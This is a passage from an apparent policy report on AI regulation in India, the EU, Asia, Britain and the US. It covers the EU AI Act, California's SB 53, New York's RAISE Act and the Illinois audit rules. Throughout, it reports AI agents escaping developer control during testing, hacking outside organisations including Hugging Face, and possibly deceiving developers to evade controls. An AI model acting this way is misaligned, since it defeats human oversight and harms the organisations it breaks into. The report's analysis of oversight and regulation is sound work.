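The finished model then has to pass checks before the start-up can pilot it. Testers look for bias, unfair results, and weaknesses in security and robustness, and they assess whether the model's decisions can be explained. High-risk applications also need large-scale safety testing. An oversight body of data holders, developers, technology firms, sector experts and civil society groups would register the participants, certify models and audit the training. A government authority could suspend or revoke activities that broke the rules.

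Joining the DEPA framework is voluntary. Its handbook is "explicitly a draft for discussion", according to *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* by iSPIRT, the volunteer-run group that helped MeitY develop it. The checks would apply only to models that developers build through the framework, so a company that trains on web text or its own data could ignore them. EdexLive's *MeitY unveils DEPA framework for AI training* reports that the framework does not replace anyone's duties under the data protection law or sector rules.

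Firms that remember the permission rule of March 2024 still have grounds to fear a licensing system. Such a system usually consists of registration, a certificate before launch and an authority that can stop non-compliant work. The framework would become a licensing system if parliament required the certificate to sell AI in India, or if hospitals and banks refused to share data outside the framework. The government already plans an approved list for its own purchases. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that only selected companies could bid for AI projects in central and state government departments, Business Standard reported.

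iSPIRT makes the opposite argument about small firms. Safety and privacy requirements are becoming more demanding, and large companies can afford to meet them on their own. If the state provides shared safeguards, a start-up does not have to build its own. Whether this helps will depend on how long certification takes and what it costs.

The framework also gives the state little influence over the models that worried officials in the spring, because a developer does not need Indian hospital records to train a model that can break into software.

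### Whom could an Indian regulator give orders to?

The government has not published a draft of the law, but officials have described two powers that it might contain. In June they told Business Standard that the risk framework would set conditions for frontier companies dealing with Indian users, and would let the central government order a halt to a particular AI tool or service in an emergency. Neither power would have much effect on someone with nothing to lose in India.

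India could enforce a law against an Indian developer because the company's directors, staff and bank accounts are in the country. A regulator could order the developer to give notice of a large training run, submit the model for testing, guard the weights or delay the release, and a court could enforce the order. The regulator could also act through the developer's chip suppliers. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies provide more than 45,000 processors at an average price of about ₹115 an hour each. Training a model with 100 billion weights, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about three months at 40 per cent of their top speed, and would cost about ₹48 crore at that price. A supplier would notice a customer of this size, and a law could require the supplier to report it.

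This is the strongest control India could have over any developer, but it does not cover the firms whose models alarmed officials. The government also has an interest in the success of the firms that are covered. It has selected 20 Indian foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) for development, and the minister who chairs the group preparing the law also oversees the programme that subsidises their computing. A regulator under the same minister might hesitate to delay a model that the government had subsidised. If the developer publishes the model's weights, an order to stop would shut down its own service but not the copies on other people's machines.

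A foreign firm that sells access from servers abroad is harder to control, but it still wants Indian customers, so the regulator could make market access conditional on test results, incident reports, a representative in India who can receive orders, or blocks on certain uses. It could also restrict the firm's customers, for example by forbidding banks to connect a particular model to their payment systems. If the firm refused, the government could try to block its service. Section 69A of the IT Act already lets the central government order online content blocked on grounds such as national security and public order, and in June 2020 it used this power against TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. Failing a safety test is not one of the grounds, so a new law would have to add it.

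Some users would get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. The block would mostly affect ordinary businesses, including those that had built products on the model. It would also hurt the government, because CERT-In uses Mythos to look for software flaws. The government could therefore threaten to block a small supplier more credibly than one on which much of Indian industry depends.

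Indian law could reach little of what the firm does before it sells anything. An Indian regulator could demand documents about training and testing, but could not inspect a laboratory in San Francisco without the company's consent or help from the American authorities. This matters because the agents that entered Indian organisations' systems were still being tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have customers in India and would have reason to cooperate after such an incident, but a laboratory with no Indian business could cause the same damage without risking any sales. Section 75 of the IT Act covers offences that people commit abroad against computers in India, but India would need another government's help to bring anyone to trial.

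The developer of a foreign open-weight model may have no office, customers or income in India. The government could block the page that offers the file, but other sites can host copies, and the block would not affect copies already in the country. The regulator would have to regulate the people who run the model and the companies that help them. It could tell a bank to test the model before using it on loan applications, or order a start-up to close a public chatbot built on it. It could also require data centres to check on customers who rent enough chips to run a very large model. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes and needs at least three H100 chips. But users can compress the weights to a quarter of that size, with some loss of quality, and run the model on one chip, and smaller models run on a good home computer.

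Technical safeguards don't help much here either. *India's Techno-Legal Vision For AI Governance* (Jain, 2026) reports that the government's principal scientific adviser recommends building them in from the design stage. But a foreign developer outside India's reach has no obligation to do so, and users can remove the safeguards anyway.

The government is nevertheless encouraging the use of open-weight models. Krishnan warned on 8 October that closed models could send Indian data abroad and learn from it, and Financial Express reports that India is turning to open models it can run without such transfers. A foreign company or government also cannot cut off a ministry's access to its own copy. For the same reason, the Indian government cannot switch off a copy that someone else is running. Nappinai wants specific AI offences created to deter misuse. These would cover a person with a private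 copy, but the police could enforce them only if they found out who was running it.

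## What do the AI laws of Europe and other countries in Asia require?

If India passed an AI law, it would be following other Asian countries. Japan passed one in May 2025, South Korea's took effect in January 2026, and Vietnam's took effect in March 2026. The European Union's AI Act came earlier and goes further than any of these laws. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies in stages, and binds any company that offers an AI system or model in the EU's 27 member states, wherever the company is based. One part of the Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and the other places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Act does not cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security.

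### Uses of AI, sorted by risk

The Act bans a few uses outright. Since February 2025, for example, employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

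India's rules of February 2026 require platforms to label or remove synthetic images, while the European ban applies to the tool that makes them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, also covers a general image generator if users can predictably make such images with it and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

High-risk uses are the tier below the banned ones. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will have to look for risks and reduce them, check its training data for bias, keep logs and technical documentation, and design the software so that a recruiter can overrule it. It must also declare that the software meets the requirements and register it in an EU database. The same rules cover AI that marks exams, scores borrowers or helps border guards, and AI that serves as a safety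 component in products such as lifts and medical devices. Public bodies and some private firms must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, is consulting on a draft form for that assessment.

Some other systems have only transparency duties. Chatbot providers must tell people they are talking to a machine, and providers of generative AI must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. These duties began on 2 August 2026, though generators already on the market had four more months to add the marks. Most remaining AI, such as spam filters, has no new duties.

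A system's class depends on its purpose. That works for hiring software, but the model behind a chatbot can write a poem, screen a CV or look for flaws in a bank's software. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU market, for example to public health or security.

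The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model that it considers equally capable. Doubling the training text of a model at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take it over the threshold, to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The developer of a model that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, and may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* points out that the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops. It will probably need to, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same training compute.

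*Article 55*, a copy of the legal text published online by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, lists the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against intruders.

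Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. But protecting weights from theft does little good once anyone can download them. That leaves evaluation before publication as the only one of the four duties that can prevent much harm.

In July 2025 the EU published a more detailed, voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to test for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people. It also decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not release a model that exceeds that limit. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as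 two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signing doesn't prove compliance, since the 2026 regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The code's main weakness is that each developer sets its own limit for acceptable risk. A regulator can check whether a company kept to its limit, but will find it harder to argue that the limit was too high.

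### What the Commission has done with its powers

Developers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the duties until a year later. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation in force since 10 August governs how the Commission gets technical access to a model, appoints outside experts and runs proceedings that may end in a fine.

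The AI Office began by sending companies written requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the Office. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

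In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control. On 6 November it sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since.

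Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Lisbon that the Commission had to ask because the companies' incident reports still had not given it an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. The companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is a serious problem for a law that relies on developers to report. Victims may also miss an intrusion, as those in India did, so a duty to report can fail because neither the developer nor the victim knows about the incident.

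Virkkunen also said the Act requires developers to use outside testers. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not specify who must carry it out. The expectation that outsiders take part comes mainly from the voluntary code, so a developer could contest a fine based solely on a failure to use them.

By early December, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission officially confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not yet fined any developer under the general-purpose rules.

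Any such case will depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this prevents the Commission from acting on the summer's incidents. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules, which do not apply during testing, start to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

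The text partly supports each side. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 makes developers assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, and that duty would mean little if it began only at release. The Commission's case is easier to make where the escaped agents ran on a model already on sale, because its developer had duties at the time. The exemption is a strong defence where the developer never released the model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter authoritatively.

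The Office is also small. In the spring, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since written to EU leaders to point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results, and to use its full powers if the answers are unsatisfactory. India would face the same difficulty with fewer specialists.

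### What the EU postponed

The EU has postponed much of the other part of the Act. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

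The official reason is that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to meet the Act's broad requirements, and some countries had not set up the authorities meant to enforce the Act. The seller of hiring software would have had to guess what counted as adequate accuracy, pay for an assessment, and perhaps pay again when the standards appeared. In July 2025, large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Lawmakers also argued that small firms would bear the heaviest burden.

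In November 2025, more than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions attacked the wider reform package, which also covered data protection, as a rollback of digital rights. The delay means that job applicants rejected by faulty software will go another 16 months without the protections the Act promised. It also rewards companies and governments that did not prepare, even though the dates had been public since 2024.

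A provision on older systems strengthens this objection. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Hiring software that reaches private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years outside the high-risk rules. Most software changes often, so many products will lose this protection, but the provision gives companies a reason to release early and put off improvements.

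The missing standards justified some delay, since a rule protects few people if nobody knows how to meet it, but not a lasting exemption. The EU could have postponed the date and still required every system on the market to comply after a further period, as Vietnam has done.

### South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the European law in outline, with separate rules for sensitive uses and for very large models. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring, lending, medical care and energy supply. Providers of high-impact AI must also have a risk management plan, human supervision, and records they can show the authorities.

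South Korea's duties for large models begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. The model must also use the most advanced technology and be able to seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Its developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. When the law took effect, officials said that no model yet met all the criteria. A South Korean developer could therefore train a model well above the European threshold without taking on these duties.

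Under the Korean law, a company that fails to notify users or defies an order to correct a violation can be fined at most 30 million won, about US$20,000. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could learn the rules. A large foreign developer would hardly notice a fine of that size, but it might still comply because it wants to sell to Korean companies and public bodies and avoid a dispute with the ministry. Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative for the ministry to deal with.

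Japan's AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, mainly promotes research and use, and it has no penalties. It created a headquarters under the prime minister to draw up a national AI plan, and it says companies should cooperate with government policy. If someone uses AI to violate people's rights, the government can investigate, give advice and publish what it finds. Ministers argued that existing criminal and copyright law covers much of the harm, and that strict rules would discourage companies in a country that was slow to adopt AI.

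In an early case, in January 2026, the Japanese government asked X, Musk's social network, to stop its chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month, but British and European regulators were also pressing it, so Japan's request may not have been the reason. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which carries heavy fines. Publicity and advice may be enough to sway a company that cares about its reputation in Japan.

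Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and divides systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems and notify the science ministry of any they rate medium or high risk. Some high-risk systems need a certificate before they go on the market, and foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a contact point in the country. Systems that predate the law have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. The law allows administrative penalties, prosecution and damages. It leaves much of the detail to government decrees, so it is too early to judge how strict it will be.

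Of the three laws, Vietnam's is the closest to what officials in Delhi have described, because it governs foreign products in a country that develops few models of its own. It also relies on providers to classify their own risk, as India's draft rules for telecom operators do, so a company that underrates its risk may escape attention until something goes wrong.

### Britain's tests without a statute

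The United Kingdom's approach is almost the opposite of South Korea's. It has no AI statute, but its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tested more leading models than most regulators could. Existing regulators apply general principles in their own sectors, much as in India. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not yet introduced a bill.

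The institute's staff can search for dangerous abilities themselves instead of relying on developers' accounts. In December 2025, it reported that it had evaluated more than 30 advanced models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. It also found that safeguards were getting harder to break, as its experts needed hours to break one developer's newer model, compared with minutes for an earlier one. Developers have used such results to fix their safeguards before release.

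But they give the institute access voluntarily, and the institute cannot delay a release or make a company fix a flaw. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments. A regulator could have decided who was right if there had been a statutory duty.

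The European Commission now has powers that Britain lacks, but it needs expertise that Britain has more of. India has so far acquired neither the powers nor the expertise. Expertise takes longer to build than powers, and a regulator that cannot test a model has to rely on its developer's claims.

### The Brussels effect

India and the EU both depend heavily on models from abroad, so the value of their rules depends largely on whether foreign companies change what they do. The law professor Anu Bradford called the EU's influence on companies and laws elsewhere the "Brussels effect". Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied her idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the AI Act was still a draft. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside Europe because it suits them, from a de jure effect, in which other governments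 copy the rules.

A foreign company facing new EU rules can sell one compliant product everywhere, make a separate version for Europe, or stay out of Europe. Suppose it would earn R in Europe before the cost of complying, and that complying there costs C. Keeping a separate European version costs a further D, while applying the rules worldwide costs a further W in extra work or lost sales elsewhere. If C plus the smaller of D and W is more than R, the company stays out. Otherwise, it sells a single product if W is smaller and makes a European version if D is smaller.

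Siegmann and Anderljung discuss what affects these amounts. A large market with wealthy customers raises R, and a product the company cannot easily split into versions raises D. The regulator also needs the skill and resources to enforce its rules, or the company can ignore them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the de facto effect to be most likely for high-risk systems from large American technology companies. Nobody can test that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027.

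Companies can respond to the same law in different ways. When Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Microsoft offered its main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, so that the GDPR would not cover them. Both companies had to comply in Europe, but Facebook earned its money from personal data, so it had far more to lose by applying the rules elsewhere.

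AI companies have more often adapted to Europe alone. After Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. It restored the service with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Apple withheld Apple Intelligence from European iPhones in 2024, citing competition rules, and released it the following spring. These companies could easily switch off a feature by country, so D was small and a temporary absence cost them little.

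In 2024, Meta published open-weight Llama models that could process images, but its licence denied them to people and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Law-abiding European firms lost the use of the models, but anyone willing to ignore the licence could still obtain a copy, so withholding an open-weight model from a region does not keep the capability out.

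All these cases arose from data protection or competition law, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models may have more effect outside Europe than those laws did. A company usually trains a model once and protects one set of weights, and training a second model for Europe would be very expensive. If the company evaluates its model properly for the Commission, users in India also benefit. Most large developers signed the EU's code, but several had published safety frameworks before it existed, so their signatures do not prove that the EU changed their behaviour.

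The de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU law, is easier to see. South Korea and Vietnam both sort AI uses by risk, and South Korea also has a compute threshold, but each chose lighter duties or left more to later decrees. Japan and India considered the European law but decided against a general statute, at least at first. The EU has also delayed its own high-risk rules, which gives other governments a reason to wait before copying them.

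Pressure from a company's home government can also affect enforcement. Bloomberg reports that President Donald Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States. If the Commission fears retaliation, developers will take its threats less seriously, however large the EU market is.

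An Indian regulator would have less to bargain with for now. India has one of the largest groups of ChatGPT users in the world, but in November 2025 OpenAI gave them a free year of a paid plan, so it makes little profit there now and is spending money to win future customers. The company would probably accept conditions that required little extra work, such as handing over the test results it had already prepared for Europe. A burdensome demand that only India made, such as a separate model or a long wait for approval, would give it a reason to release the product in India last.

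## How do the United States and China govern the companies that build the strongest models?

The developers whose models worry officials in Delhi and Brussels have their laboratories mainly in the United States and China. Governments there can regulate a developer while it is training and internally testing a model, before it sells the model abroad. Three American states have passed laws that do this to some extent, while the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. China makes companies register a chatbot before they offer it to the public, but officials mainly check the content the chatbot produces.

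### California's law for frontier developers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion fragments of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the law would cover its developer.

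Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The state does not set a minimum standard for any of this, but a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

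By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part in them. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on those uses.

SB 53 explicitly covers models that a company uses internally, while lawyers dispute how far the EU's law applies to them. A large developer must assess the risk that such a model will get around the developer's controls, and normally sends a confidential summary of the assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months.

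The law narrowly defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

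Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control and the theft of weights count as critical incidents only if they kill or injure someone. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had no known casualties and caused far less than $1 billion of known damage. The only category that could have required OpenAI to report it is probably the one for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills, so the exclusion might not apply, but the state would still have to show that the agents had deceived the company and not merely broken out.

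Lawmakers chose this narrow definition. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill, while industry groups opposed it. The narrow definition is hard to reconcile with the legislature's own finding that reports should warn the authorities of emerging risks, because an escape that harms nobody can be such a warning.

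California still learned a good deal because, by the state's account, OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to it. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI also does not depend on SB 53's definition, because a claim of unfair competition or public nuisance does not require 50 victims or $1 billion of damage.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU could fine a developer of that size 600 times as much. SB 53's whistleblower provisions may matter more than the fine. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation, and no frontier developer may punish them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general. These provisions help when a company knows about a problem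 but does not report it, though not when, as the European Commission found, the company has lost track of what its agents are doing.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that the bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

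Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, does not ban deploying dangerous models and uses the same revenue test as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the changes cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

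New York remains stricter than California in some respects. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the developers also share the cost of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make detailed rules. New York can therefore adapt some duties without new legislation, and its regulator does not depend entirely on the state budget. But the shorter reporting deadline applies to the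 same narrow set of incidents as in California.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It copies most of the California and New York laws, including New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. Large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, and from January 2028 they must publish frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

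Lawyers disagree about how to describe the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state rules, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. The second description is more accurate for frontier developers, because the thresholds and definitions are almost identical and a company can use much the same documents in all three states. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so large developers are unlikely to leave them to avoid publishing a framework.

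### Who will audit the developers?

An Illinois auditor starts with the developer's published framework. Suppose the framework says the company will test whether every new model can help users with biological weapons and will have senior staff review the results before release. The auditor asks for the unredacted test records and the minutes of the review, and checks whether the people in charge had the authority to stop the release. The auditor reports any material departure from the law's requirements, explains it and recommends improvements.

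The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it passed one chamber, bars an AI developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may require it to work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking or copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

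This arrangement can expose a company that ignores its own rules. It is less useful against a company with weak rules, because the auditor checks compliance and need not test the model. If a company's framework required only a brief test for cyberattack skills, the company could run that test, pass the audit and release a model with a dangerous skill the test had missed. The auditor might point out the weakness in its recommendations, but the state could not block the release on that basis.

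The law's requirements will also make suitable auditors hard to find, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers.

California has started to build a profession of AI auditors. SB 813, one of two bills Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them if, for example, they misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. No developer has to hire one, according to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). But if someone sues over harm from an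 AI system, a court may consider an audit, though it does not settle the case, so developers still have some reason to pay for a good one.

From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with California's AI rules to register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the independence rules, which include a ban on auditors accepting a job with the company they are auditing. The state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

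Illinois developers will need their first auditors from the day California's criteria for verification organisations are due, a year before California has to open its register. Illinois may therefore have to judge the first auditors' competence largely from their own reports.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says California is acting because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

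### Washington's attempts to override the states

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers training models using more than 10²⁶ operations to report the training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later, he signed an order directing agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI, according to Alston & Bird.

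Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters argued that a company should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents, including many Republican governors, objected that Congress would cancel state protections without replacing them.

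Trump returned to the issue of state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome, and agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states that kept such laws. He also asked for a proposal for a federal statute. A president cannot cancel a state law by ordering his officials to oppose it, so California's law stayed in force, and New York and Illinois later completed theirs.

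The three states have prepared for a federal law in their own statutes. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. All three states also let a developer meet state incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and Illinois extends this to the rest of its law if the federal standard includes comparable audits. The standard can be a guidance document that is voluntary at federal level, but once a developer has told the state that it will follow the document, failing to do so violates state law.

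In June 2026, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. A developer that takes part may learn about a flaw before release, as it might from Britain's institute. The administration was stricter about foreign access, and that same month it restricted two Anthropic models on national security grounds.

### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

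On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it.

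The accord could still improve how the companies run themselves. A safety team that reports to a board committee can raise concerns without going through an executive who is in a hurry to release a model. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an outside auditor from 2028, so for signatories in that group the accord mainly brings the requirement forward. The accord does not create a public body that can compare the auditors' findings or punish a company that dismisses a critical auditor. It also does not cover developers that did not sign.

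Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The appointment alone cannot give Clayton the power to fine a company or halt a release. When he took the job, Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier developers.

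The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and it can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. On 30 September, an official confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

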